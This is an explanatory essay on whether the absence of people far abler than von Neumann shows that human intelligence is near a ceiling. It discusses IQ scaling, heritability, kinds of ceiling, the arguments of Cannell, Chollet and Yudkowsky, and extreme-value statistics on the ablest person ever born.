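# Does the absence of vastly smarter people show that human intelligence is near a ceiling?

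## What would it mean for human intelligence to be near a ceiling?

About 100 billion people have lived so far, and there is no record of anyone as far above John von Neumann as he was above the average person. Von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computer design, and other eminent scientists thought he was quicker than they were. He was a *cognitive outlier*, a person whose mental ability is far beyond that of almost everyone else who has lived. If so many births have produced no outlier far beyond him, human intelligence may already be close to its limit. This inference is the *argument from missing outliers*. Whether it holds depends a good deal on what "intelligence", "ceiling" and "near" mean in its conclusion.

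### What intelligence tests measure

*Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) repeats a much-cited definition of intelligence as a very general capability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly and learn from experience. Psychologists measure it with batteries of short tasks, such as defining words, repeating digits backwards or completing abstract patterns. People who do well on one task tend to do well on all the others, however different the tasks look. Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904. John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 studies and found the same pattern in every one, together with a common component, called the general factor or *g*, that accounted for around 40% of the differences between people's scores. More recently, *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*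 put the figure at 38.9% among 76,783 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The rest of the variation reflects narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skill at particular tests, and measurement error.

Nobody yet knows what causes *g*. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* points out that the correlations are the primary fact, and that a single general intelligence is only one interpretation of them. In a rival theory called mutualism, separate abilities help one another grow during childhood, which produces the correlations without any single underlying power. If *g* were one physical quantity, such as the speed of nerve signals, it might have one physical limit. If it instead results from many processes working together, there may be many limits, and a person could be close to some of them and far from others.

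An IQ score turns test performance into a position among other people. Test makers try the tasks on a large sample, set the average score at 100 and set the *standard deviation* (SD), the usual unit of spread in a population, at 15 points. They also fit the scores to a *normal distribution*, the bell-shaped curve on which most people sit near the average and numbers thin out ever faster further away. About 68% of people fall within one SD of the average. Roughly 2% score above 130, which is two SDs up, and about one person in 740 scores above 145. (Tests lose their grip not far beyond that.)

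Scoring high on every ability is rarer than scoring equally high on one. *Beyond Simple Averaging* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes a client who takes three moderately correlated tests and scores one, two and three SDs above average. Most of the psychology students and psychologists surveyed averaged the three results and answered 130. The correct combined score is 137, because few people do that well across all three tests. Someone who scored two SDs above average on each test would also get 137. So an outlier in overall ability need not have the highest score in any single ability.

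The IQ scale cannot express ratios. Haier (2014) explains in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* that inches and grams have a true zero and IQ points do not, so a person with an IQ of 130 is not 30% smarter than a person with an IQ of 100, and "twice as intelligent" has no defined meaning. With height, we can calculate both rank and ratio. If men in some country average 175 cm with an SD of 7 cm, a man two SDs above average is 189 cm tall, which is 8% taller than average. An IQ score gives only the rank, so nobody can work out from it whether von Neumann's brain did slightly more than an average one or vastly more.

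Even the differences between IQ scores are doubtful measures of differences in ability. Haier treats IQ as an interval scale, though he adds that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* goes further and argues that the scores are at best ordinal, meaning that they rank people, but equal gaps in points need not be equal gaps in ability. The average used as the reference point also shifts over time. Matthews and Turkheimer (2017), in *Flynn, the Age-Table Method, and a metatheory of intelligence*, recount how the philosopher James Flynn noticed in the 1980s that scores had risen by as much as one SD in fifty years. After a rise of that size, an average person would score about 115 against the old norms.

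### Genes and the differences between people

A *gene variant* is one of the forms that a stretch of DNA can take. Each person inherits two copies of almost every stretch, one from each parent. Thousands of variants each have a small effect on test scores.

*Heritability* is the share of the differences between people in a trait that is associated with their genetic differences, in one population and one environment. A heritability of 0.7 does not mean that genes make up 70% of anyone's intelligence, a misreading that MedlinePlus, the health site of the US National Library of Medicine, warns against. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that twin and sibling studies estimate the heritability of general intelligence at about 0.6 to 0.8, while the common variants that researchers can read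 directly from DNA account for about 0.2. Estimates are much lower for young children than for adults.

*Additive variation* means differences between people that come from many gene variants whose small effects add up, so a helpful variant adds the same amount whatever else its carrier has inherited. Deary and colleagues conclude that interactions between variants are not a major source of differences in intelligence.

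None of this shows where a ceiling would be. Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait comes from genetic differences, not how high the trait could go. Intelligence test scores rose by up to a standard deviation during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain, yet they stayed just as heritable within each generation.

### Four ceilings

The *gene-pool ceiling* is the highest ability that any combination of the gene variants now carried by humans could produce. *The new genetics of intelligence* (Plomin and von Stumm, 2018) gives an example of genetic scoring that also illustrates this ceiling. The example uses ten places in the genome where one variant is associated with higher intelligence, and a person's score is the number of copies of those variants they carry. A person can have up to two copies at each place, so scores can range from 0 to 20.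 The ceiling is therefore 20, and it would still be 20 in a population where nobody had ever scored above 14.

The *selection ceiling* is the level above which more intelligence leads, on balance, to fewer offspring. Suppose that a larger brain makes its owner a better hunter but uses so much food that fewer of the owner's children survive lean years. Natural selection then stops favouring larger brains, even though they remain possible. People can be above this ceiling, but they leave fewer descendants. The ceiling also changes with circumstances. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* points out that a brain's higher energy use, which may once have been a serious disadvantage, barely matters to people with plenty to eat.

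The *neural ceiling* is the highest ability that any brain built of living neurons could reach, whatever its genes. Nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second at best, so information takes longer to cross a bigger brain, and at some size the delay may cancel the benefit of extra neurons. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* argues that physics may well stop the human brain from evolving ever greater intelligence.

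The last kind is the *absolute ceiling*, the highest ability possible for any mind, whatever it is made of. Physics seems to impose one. reggieraye's blog essay *Universal Limits on Intelligence* lists some of the known bounds, including Landauer's principle (erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy) and the Bekenstein bound (a region of given size and energy can hold only so much information). These are limits on computing, and nobody has worked out how much intelligence they would allow.

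Being near one ceiling implies nothing about the distance to another. If a new, helpful mutation added an eleventh place to Plomin and von Stumm's ten, the gene-pool ceiling would rise from 20 to 22 with no change in what neurons or physics permit. A mouse with the best possible combination of mouse variants would be exactly at its species' gene-pool ceiling but far below the neural ceiling, since human brains are also made of neurons. No combination of human genes can beat the best possible neural brain, and no neural brain can beat the best possible mind, but the gaps between these ceilings could be any size. The selection ceiling has no fixed place in this order. Depending on the disadvantages of higher intelligence, it could be below the gene-pool ceiling, or above it and out of reach until new mutations arise.

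The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain is about a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limits on computing allow. Jacob Cannell rejects that figure in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. But both positions concern the energy used per operation, and a brain that used as little as physics allows could still be small, slow or badly organised for mathematics.

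### How near is near?

Whether human intelligence is "near" a ceiling depends on the unit of measurement and the reference point. Suppose the gene-pool ceiling lay five SDs above von Neumann. That distance is enormous compared with the differences among living people, since five SDs separate an average person from roughly the top one in 3.5 million. But it might be barely noticeable on a scale that runs from a mouse to a human.

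The research project AI Impacts tried to find such a unit in *The range of human intelligence*. It acknowledges that no good measure exists for comparing different kinds of organism, but it offers two rough ones. One is performance on tasks that people care about. The other is the effort it would take to build a machine that performs at a given level. The human range looks wide when measured by performance. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero, while someone scored 100. The range could still be narrow in terms of building effort, because human brains are so alike. Both can be true if small changes in a brain make large differences to what it can do.

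AI Impacts also cautions against using the spread of human ability to judge how hard improvement is. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but adding a random part won't necessarily make it better. Differences between people may come mostly from how much has gone wrong in each of them, in which case the gap between an average person and von Neumann is a poor guide to how much improvement is possible beyond von Neumann.

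The question has a clear answer in chess. Elo ratings, which predict who will beat whom, run from around 800 for a beginner to around 2800 for a world champion. The best human players have stayed in the 2800s for decades, but programs rated on the same scale are now hundreds of points higher, so the human plateau was not a ceiling on chess skill. No such rating exists for general intelligence.

Whether human intelligence looks close to a ceiling can depend on the reference point. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *why do people think humans are stupid* compares people with earlier hominids, who were slightly less intelligent and lived for millions of years without building a civilisation. The contributor infers that people today may be about as unintelligent as a species can be and still have one. This is speculative, since civilisation also needed language, farming and enough people,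 but the hominids' history is at least as consistent with humans being far below their limits as with their being close to them.

### Ability and achievement

Nearly all the evidence about historical figures concerns what they achieved, but the argument from missing outliers depends on what they were able to do. Ability and achievement are only loosely related. Deary and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.8 between test scores at about age 11 and school examination results at 16. That is very high for psychology, but even a correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation in results unexplained. Test scores correlate only moderately with performance at work.

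Gaps in output can also be far larger than the gaps in ability behind them. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, and adds that it is unclear how much of this reflects general ability and how much reflects learning or other skills. Some of the difference could come from small advantages multiplying. If a discovery takes nine steps, a researcher who is 30% better than another at each step would be about ten times as productive. Output can also understate ability, since a person of unequalled ability who never learned to read would have left no theorems. Because only achievements are on record, the lack of any far beyond von Neumann's is weaker evidence of a ceiling than a lack of ability far beyond his would be.

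### If intelligence is not one scale

So far "higher" has meant higher on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that such a scale exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and a mind can be good with some and hopeless with others. Giving a mind a single score requires sorting tasks into types and deciding how much each type counts. No way of doing this is better than all the others, and the same mind will get very different scores under methods that are about equally reasonable. If they are right, there is no single ceiling against which to measure humanity, much as there is no single greatest possible athlete against whom to measure the best decathlete.

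The objection is weaker within one species than across species. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely partly on Howard Gardner's theory that people have several separate intelligences, which *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* describes as disputed for lack of evidence. Carroll's 400 studies count against the theory, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that IQ puzzles may measure a more general set of capacities in humans. Their main argument holds even if human abilities are correlated, because it requires only that there be no correct weighting for comparing a human with an octopus or a computer. *g* comes from correlations among human scores, so it does not supply that weighting.

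The gene-pool and selection ceilings compare humans with other humans, so they still make rough sense on one scale. However, *Beyond Structure and Change* finds that *g* robustly describes where children stand relative to one another but does not by itself organise change within a child. Abilities that are correlated across a population may not all increase together in a person, or a lineage, that goes beyond the present range.

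The neural and absolute ceilings need restating, which can be done in two ways. One is to ask about each ability separately, such as how much a brain could hold in working memory or how quickly it could learn a language. Humans might be near the limit for one ability and far from it for another, and where abilities compete for the same tissue there would be a *trade-off*, in which a gain in one brings a loss in another. The other way is to ask whether some possible mind would beat the best humans at every ability. Such a mind would come out ahead however anyone weighted the abilities, so the comparison needs no agreed scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes close to this when he defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who quote his definition, think such all-round superiority is a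 less likely outcome for AI than a mixture of superhuman strengths and odd weaknesses. Their forecast is about which minds will get built, so it leaves open whether an all-round better mind is possible.

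## How does the argument from missing outliers run?

Jacob Cannell, who rejected Yudkowsky's figure for the brain's energy efficiency, made the argument in 2023. He was debating whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would soon leave humanity far behind, which he thought unlikely. The exchange began with the objection that Einstein did vastly more science than an average person on a brain with no more computing power, so an AI might go further in the same direction through better software alone.

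Cannell replied that fame exaggerates differences in ability. Science is close to a winner-take-all race, so brilliant people such as Lorentz and Minkowski are much less well known than Einstein. He added that evolution varies brains at random and that harmful mutations lower performance. In his view, the most intelligent people therefore show the brain's upper potential, and their ability clearly levels off.

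Suppose a factory makes thousands of engines to one design, and nearly every engine has a few faults. Most will run below the design's limit. But if the best engines all deliver about the same power, that is probably close to the limit.

A commenter called Vivek asked what evidence Cannell had that harmful mutations cause most of the differences between people, or that ability levels off near the top. The differences might instead come from helpful mutations that have not yet spread, or from trade-offs. In either case, the most able people could be well short of what a brain can do. In reply, Cannell guessed that all fields together have had perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 top contributors, and he denied that von Neumann was ten times as capable as Einstein, the mathematician Terence Tao or the chess champion Garry Kasparov. He argued that at least a few of the 100 billion people born should have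 been 10 or 100 times as capable as von Neumann, and he saw no evidence of any.

IQ scores have no meaningful ratios, so "ten times" needs another measure. Vivek suggested comparing how productive two scientists would be with the same equipment and assistants. He was 90% confident that 1,000 Einsteins would contribute more to theoretical physics than 10,000 average scientists, and 60% confident that the same was true of chemistry. Cannell roughly accepted both figures. He therefore allowed that an Einstein may be worth ten ordinary scientists, but not that anyone has been worth ten Einsteins.

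Cannell's conclusion is about brains with the same basic design as ours, so his argument requires only something like a neural ceiling, not an absolute one. He said that the brain is not perfectly optimised for intelligence. He also accepted Vivek's summary of his position, that the threefold growth in brain size from chimpanzees to humans mattered because it made language and accumulated knowledge possible, and that another threefold increase would not bring a comparable gain.

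### Chollet's version

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, started from a similar observation in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In the passages Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet reasons that if the brain were the defining factor in problem-solving, people with IQs far outside the normal range would live lives far outside the normal range too. They would solve problems that others had thought unsolvable and take over the world, but Chollet says that in practice they do neither.

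In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum debate about Chollet's essay, one participant objects that he ignores base rates. Another, who also rejects Chollet's conclusion but finds the objection too hasty, replies that most people with exceptionally high IQs solve no major problems, and asks how many of the millions above 150 have won a Nobel Prize or Fields Medal. The objection still holds. Suppose 1,000 living people have solved a major problem, half of them have IQs above 150, and three million people score that high. Only one in 6,000 high scorers would have solved a major problem, which seems to support Chollet, but the figure for everyone else would be about one in 16 million. High scorers would therefore be more than 2,000 times as likely to succeed. (These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would make the same point.) Chollet's observation is more convincing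 as a claim about how much power high intelligence brings: even the ablest people have nothing like the control over the world that some writers expect of a superhuman AI.

Chollet's explanation also differs from Cannell's in that he places the limit in people's surroundings. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have grown up with a single language of fewer than 5,000 words, no writing and few intellectual challenges. Even today, he thinks, the environment holds people back more than the brain does. He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt while leaving the rest of the line unchanged.

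If Chollet is right, Cannell's evidence is much weaker. A person with a far better brain than von Neumann's would face the same limits as everyone else and might achieve no more than von Neumann did. The lack of greater achievements would then result from limits in libraries, colleagues and available problems, and would not show where the brain's own ceiling is. Chollet's 2017 argument therefore doesn't depend on any of the four ceilings.

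Chollet goes further in a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*François Chollet*). He says Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that Einstein might otherwise have remained a patent clerk. He adds that many people today are probably at genius level but "you wouldn't know", because they never express it. Anyone who believes this can't also be confident that we would have noticed an even abler person.

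In his essay, Chollet also argues that no single human can design an intelligence in one lifetime, because otherwise it would already have happened over billions of attempts. A participant in the forum debate objects that this reasoning would count against solving any unsolved problem. In 1900, it would have shown that nobody could build an aeroplane.

More recently Chollet has described something closer to a true ceiling. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes a post in which Chollet defines intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. Chollet compares raising the ratio to making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is nearly spherical. Towell interprets the ratio as how efficiently a mind turns experience into general knowledge, and thinks Chollet means that humans are already near the bound. That would be an absolute ceiling, since no material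 could make a ball rounder than a sphere.

Towell accepts that humans may be nearly optimal at learning from few examples, but denies that this makes them nearly optimal overall. People can consider only about seven items at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but it doesn't let its owner see how all 500 interact. Protein folding is Towell's example of a problem that depends on such interactions, and the AI system AlphaFold succeeded at it after decades of human effort. So even if there is a bound on learning efficiency and humans are close to it, other minds could still be far more capable.

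### Versions that limit every mind

A contributor to another online discussion was 60% confident that human hardware could in principle be as intelligent as anything can be, and guessed that the limit for any agent is 8 to 12 standard deviations above the present human average. That would be an IQ of 220 to 280, if scores that high were meaningful.

The contributor gave three reasons. First, intelligence has helped those who had it to reproduce, so evolution should have pushed it close to the limit. Second, mathematicians have proved that some problems are very hard for any reasoner. Third, there is no record of a successful scheme so cunning that every possible outcome served the schemer. The contributor took this to rule out a limit 20 to 50 standard deviations above average.

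The historical reason is weak, because a high limit doesn't imply that anyone has come near it. If ability follows a normal distribution, nobody would be 20 SDs above average whether the limit was at 12, 30 or 300. The contributor also left open a limit beyond 50 SDs, which would permit the same cunning schemers as a limit at 30. During the discussion, the contributor conceded that the evolutionary part of the case was weaker than it had first seemed. The mathematical results apply to every mind, but they don't show that humans are close to the best possible performance on solvable problems. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, recounts that OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that mathematicians had been unable to solve since the 1930s.

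*Richard Carrier on the Singularity* quotes the historian Richard Carrier as fairly certain that complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, sets a limit on how fast, soundly or creatively anything can think. He adds that people "ten times smarter" than he is produce no more revolutionary science or technology. But if such people exist, the outliers aren't missing, and only the extra achievements expected of them are missing. As in Chollet's version, this is evidence about how much intelligence helps, and it leaves open how high intelligence can go.

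*it's not even clear what it would mean to be a 300-IQ human* makes the more modest claim that skull size, the brain's energy supply and the speed of chemical signalling between neurons probably cap how intelligent a natural-born human can be. IQs of 250, 300 and 10,000 would then all mean roughly the same thing, that a person is at the top of the possible range. This claim requires a limit only on brains that fit inside a human skull, and that limit could be lower than the neural ceiling.

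### The premises

Cannell's version is the strongest one about the brain itself. It can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. *Many trials.* About 100 billion people have lived.
2. *Exploration.* Differences between people are wide and varied enough to reveal what human brains can do.
3. *Selection.* Natural selection has favoured intelligence, so it would have built up better brains if they were within reach.
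4. *Notice.* If anyone had been far more capable than von Neumann, we would know.
5. *Absence.* We know of no such person.

Therefore, human brains are probably near their ceiling.

Which ceiling the premises can establish depends on selection for intelligence. Without it, Cannell could conclude at most that people with roughly today's gene variants do not get far beyond von Neumann, which is a claim about the gene-pool ceiling. To establish the neural ceiling, he also has to rule out better brains that would need variants nobody yet carries. If selection had strongly favored such variants over many thousands of generations, their absence would suggest that few are possible. But Cannell describes this selection as weak, saying that more intelligent people reproduce only a little more than average.

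*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) discusses one reason to think that selection has been at work. If new mutations do serious damage to thinking, something must be removing them, or the damage would build up over generations. The obvious candidate is selection for intelligence. However, removing damage only keeps brains as good as they are.

Exploration is also open to challenge. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on the website Econlib (2013) that observation is a better guide than imagination, and that high-IQ adults show no tendency to make themselves smarter, even when they study intelligence for a living. A commenter, Carl, replied that nobody carries all the gene variants that raise intelligence, and that a person who did would be much smarter than the smartest humans on record. If so, the people we have observed are a poor guide to how intelligent even existing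 human genes could make someone.

The argument assumes that people would have noticed a vastly smarter person, but most of the 100 billion people ever born lived before modern science, and most could not read. Cannell's remark about winner-take-all fame supports this assumption for recent scientists, since someone ten times as productive as von Neumann would have been impossible to overlook at Princeton. It doesn't show that anyone would have noticed an equally gifted farmer's daughter in the Bronze Age. So the number of births that could have produced a visible outlier is much smaller than 100 billion, though nobody has a good estimate.

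### How strong is the evidence?

The premises don't have to be certain. What matters is how much more probable the missing outlier is if there is a near ceiling than if there is none. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, expresses this as

odds of a near ceiling after the evidence = odds before × P(no known outlier | near ceiling) ÷ P(no known outlier | no near ceiling).

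If human intelligence is near a ceiling, the probability of finding no outliers is about 1. The strength of the argument therefore depends on the probability of finding none if there is no near ceiling. Suppose that, without one, we should expect *n* people far more intelligent than von Neumann to have been born, each with a chance *d* of leaving a record we would recognise. If the births are independent, the chance of finding no such record is about e^(−*nd*), so the absence of outliers multiplies the odds of a near ceiling by about e^(*nd*).

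Cannell expected "at least a few" such people. If we take that to mean three, and we would have noticed all of them, their absence raises the odds of a near ceiling by a factor of e³, or about 20. Someone who began with even odds would end up about 95% confident of a near ceiling. If we would have noticed only one in ten, the factor falls to 1.35, and the same person would end up at 57%. If the expected number of births was only 0.01, the factor would be about 1.01 even if we would have noticed every such person.

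The forum estimate gives much weaker support for a ceiling. If ability follows a normal distribution all the way up, we would expect about 0.00006 people above 8 SDs among 100 billion. We would almost certainly have seen nobody that far up with or without a ceiling, so the absence of such people is practically no evidence for one.

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet can be put in the same terms. He first quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's answer to the claim that exceptional people don't solve problems once thought unsolvable: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" But his main point is that these people's brains were not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than normal. He asks us to imagine a mind with a brain 100 times the size of von Neumann's that thinks a million times faster and surpasses every human talent. We can easily imagine worlds in which such a mind could do an enormous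 amount, he says, and von Neumann would be exactly as impressive in those worlds as he was in ours. He argues that observing von Neumann therefore cannot rule out that we live in one of them.

Against an absolute ceiling I think this reply succeeds.

Whether a machine or a giant brain could outthink humanity doesn't affect which babies are born. We should expect the same number of human outliers either way, so their absence doesn't change the odds that such a mind is possible. This reply is weaker against a gene-pool ceiling, because every birth directly tests some combination of human genes. The neural ceiling is an intermediate case, because births are evidence about it only if they produce substantially different brains. Yudkowsky thinks they don't, since sexual reproduction keeps breaking up any complex new combination of genes.

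Cannell has a partial answer. Besides pointing to the absence of outliers, he thinks the ablest people are bunched together, which we would expect if improvements to a brain bring smaller and smaller gains. That would be some evidence about larger brains too, although going from the small differences between Einstein and von Neumann to a brain 100 times the size is a large extrapolation. Vivek found Cannell's view broadly plausible and became less certain of his own.

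Much therefore depends on the expected number of outliers, which is a statistical question about how far the best of 100 billion people should stand above the rest. The exploration premise depends on how much of the potential in human genes any one person has shown, and on whether someone could be born with a new kind of mental ability. The selection premise depends on whether selection favoured maximum intelligence and had time to produce it, and on what trade-offs and physical limits stood in the way. Apes provide a test of the whole inference, since the ablest chimpanzees gave no hint of what humans would do. Whether vastly smarter people are absent, and whether we would notice them, depends on how reliable the testimony about von Neumann is and on whether people would recognise a mind far beyond his, as Go players did when the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them.

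## How far above everyone else should the ablest person ever born stand?

If ability follows a normal distribution with no ceiling, the most able person ever born should be a little under 7 standard deviations above average, which would be an IQ of about 200 if tests could measure it. The second most able should be only about 2 points lower. So even without a ceiling, we should not expect anyone to have been as far above von Neumann as he was above the average person.

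These figures come from *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a set. Engineers use it to decide how high a sea wall must be to hold back the worst flood in a century.

### The largest of N draws

Take some level *x*, and let *p(x)* be the chance that a randomly chosen person is above it. Among *N* births, we expect *N* × *p(x)* people above *x*. The record will usually be close to the level at which this product equals 1, since further down there should be several people and further up there is probably nobody. In a normal distribution, *p(x)* shrinks roughly as e^(−*x*²/2), with *x* measured in SDs. Setting *N* × e^(−*x*²/2) equal to 1 gives *x* = √(2 ln *N*), where ln is the natural logarithm. That is a little too high, because the true *p(x)* is smaller than e^(−*x*²/2). Lei, Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the convergence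 rate of normal extremes*, give the standard formula with a correction:

record ≈ √(2 ln *N*) − (ln ln *N* + ln 4π) ÷ (2√(2 ln *N*))

The usual estimate of the number of births, about 117 billion, comes from *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* by the Population Reference Bureau, a US research organisation. For that many births, the first term is 7.14 and the correction is 0.40, so the record should be about 6.7 SDs. For the 8 billion people alive today, it should be about 6.3 SDs.

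The approximation is accurate enough here. A more refined formula in *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (2013) changes the first answer by less than 0.01 SD. The average record is slightly higher than the formula's value, at about 6.8 SDs, because a record can land further above that value than below it. The record would fall between about 6.6 and 7.2 SDs nine times in ten. As a check, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an average of 6.45 SDs for ten billion draws, both by numerical calculation and by simulation.

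Doubling the number of people ever born raises the expected record by only about 0.1 SD, or 1.5 IQ points. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* argues that 117 billion is far too small, but even ten times that number would raise the expected record by only 5 points.

The number of people expected above a given level, by contrast, falls extremely fast:

| SDs above average | IQ equivalent | Rarity | Expected among 117 billion births | Expected among 8 billion people |
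|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 3.7 million | 250,000 |
| 5 | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 33,500 | 2,300 |
| 6 | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 115 | 8 |
| 7 | 205 | 1 in 780 billion | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 220 | 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 0.00007 | 0.000005 |
| 10 | 250 | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

If von Neumann was 5 SDs above average, someone as far above him as he was above average would be at 10 SDs. We would need about 10²³ births to expect one such person, roughly a trillion times as many as there have been. If he was at 4 SDs, that person would be at 8, and the expected number among everyone born so far is 0.00007. We would expect one such person so far only if von Neumann was at about 3.4 SDs, an IQ of 150. Roughly one person in 2,600 reaches that level, or three million people alive today, so this estimate fits poorly with what eminent colleagues thought of him.

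The same calculation weakens Cannell's point that the ablest people seem bunched together. At the top of 117 billion draws from a normal distribution, the average gap between first and second place is about 0.14 SD, and the top ten should fit within about 6 IQ points. We should therefore see bunching even without a ceiling, at least if ability in SDs translates fairly smoothly into what people can do.

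### Where a ceiling would leave a trace

As with the forum estimate, a ceiling at 8 SDs would be practically undetectable. We would expect the ablest person ever born to be about 6.7 SDs above the mean with or without it, and finding nobody above 8 multiplies the odds of such a ceiling by only 1.00007. The absence of anyone at 10 SDs is even weaker evidence of a ceiling.

A lower ceiling would be easier to detect. A ceiling at 7 SDs would remove only 0.15 people on average, and their absence multiplies the odds that the ceiling exists by about 1.16. A ceiling at 6 SDs would remove 115 people, and one at 5 SDs about 33,500, of whom about 2,300 would otherwise be alive today. So the number of people ever born is large enough, in principle, to reveal a ceiling up to about 6 SDs, but hardly any higher. A shortage of people at 5 and 6 SDs would therefore be much better evidence that von Neumann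 was near the limit than the absence of anyone at 10 SDs, which is almost no evidence.

An IQ score is a converted rank, and somebody will always hold the top rank whether or not ability has a ceiling. The phrase "a ceiling at 5 SDs" therefore makes sense only if ability has a scale of its own, on which most people follow a normal curve that ends 5 SDs above the mean.

### Why nobody can count the people at the top

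Intelligence tests cannot do the counting. A sample of 2,000 people, used to set a test's norms, should include about three people above 145 and will usually include nobody above 160. To find 100 people above 160, the test makers would have to examine about 3.2 million people, and to find 100 above 175 they would need about 350 million. With far larger samples than usual, tests might be validated up to somewhere between 150 and 170. Hard questions run out too, since a person who answers everything correctly gives no clue to how much more they could have done. (Claims of IQs around 200 often rest on an old formula for children, under which a five-year-old who performs like a ten-year-old scores 200.)

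A larger sample alone would not solve the problem, because test makers fit the scores to a normal curve, which gives the top ranks normal-looking scores whatever their abilities. Even if everyone in the top hundred were very close to the same limit, an ideal test of this kind would still spread out their scores.

Fame is not a reliable measure of ability. Suppose ability and achievement have a correlation of 0.5 when both are put on scales that make them normally distributed. The highest achiever among a billion people would be about 6 standard deviations (SDs) above the mean in achievement but, on average, only 3 SDs above it in ability. Many people of greater ability would have achieved less. This both strengthens and weakens the argument from missing outliers. If von Neumann was only 3 SDs above the mean in ability, people twice as far above it have certainly been born, perhaps 115 of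 them. But the imperfect correlation that lowers the estimate of his ability also means that most of them could have gone unnoticed.

### How many births count?

Far fewer than 117 billion people had a chance to develop their ability and leave a record of it. PRB estimates that about 94 billion of the 117 billion were born before 1650. For most of human history, life expectancy at birth was probably only about 10 years because so many children died. PRB estimates about 12.5 billion births since 1900, and many of those people lacked adequate food or schooling.

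Suppose that one billion people have had the childhood and education needed to show exceptional ability. (The true number could be several times higher or lower.) The expected record drops only from 6.7 SDs to 6.0, but the number of people expected above any fixed level falls in proportion to the number who had this opportunity. There would be about 290 people above 5 SDs instead of 33,500, and one above 6 SDs instead of 115. A ceiling at 6 SDs would then be practically undetectable, though it could have been detected if all 117 billion people had had the same opportunity.

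Poor conditions may matter even more than these headcounts suggest. The rise in test scores that Flynn noticed was about one SD in fifty years. If everyone born before 1900 grew up in conditions that lowered the average by one SD and left the spread unchanged, a person at 6.7 SDs on today's scale would have been 7.7 SDs above the average of their own time. Such people would have been about 1,500 times rarer than they are today, so all 104.5 billion births before 1900 would have produced about as many of them as 70 million births under present conditions. Nobody knows how much of the rise in scores was a rise in ability, so this calculation only illustrates how sensitive the extremes are to a modest shift in the average.

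The calculation also assumes a normal curve, but psychologists have good evidence for that shape only within a few SDs of the average, so extrapolating it to 7 SDs is speculative. Height, for example, seems to have a somewhat thicker upper tail than a normal distribution. The former basketball player Shawn Bradley is about 7 SDs taller than the average man, and he does not have the pituitary disorder that affects many of the tallest players. A normal distribution predicts about 0.005 men that tall among the 4 billion or so alive, though one man cannot establish the shape of a distribution. If ability also has a thicker upper tail, the expected record is higher than 6.7 SDs and the absence of outliers is a little more informative.

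### What if ability is distributed like achievement?

They would be much more informative if ability were distributed like scientific output. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley counted the publications of 88 research staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory and found a *lognormal* distribution, meaning that the logarithm of output follows a normal curve. *The fair reward problem* (2019) describes his explanation, which is that small advantages multiply. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of ten sub-tasks will produce about 58 times as much. Shockley found differences of up to a hundredfold between individuals.

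Later work has confirmed that output is extremely skewed. *Publish or perish* fits a lognormal curve to the paper counts of more than three million authors in physics, engineering and computing between 1969 and 2004. *Individual research performance* (2018) finds that citation-based measures are also skewed among Italian professors in 18 fields, most strikingly in one branch of chemistry. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) finds a large skew even in researchers' beliefs about their own productivity.

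The distribution at the very top is less clear. *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists* (2009) fits a lognormal to most authors in six journals but a power law to the most prolific ones. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in output cuts the number of people by the same factor, so the tail thins out more slowly than a normal distribution's. But *Economic returns of research* notes that a wide lognormal can look like a power law over quite a large range, so the two are hard to tell apart.

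The choice between them determines whether Cannell should have expected "at least a few" people ten times as capable as von Neumann. In the lognormal case, if each SD of ability doubles a person's output, a person at 6.7 SDs would produce about 100 times as much as an average one. Someone ten times as productive as that would have to be 3.3 SDs higher, at 10 SDs, where we expect nobody. Even if each SD multiplied output by ten, the expected number of such people would be only about 0.0008.

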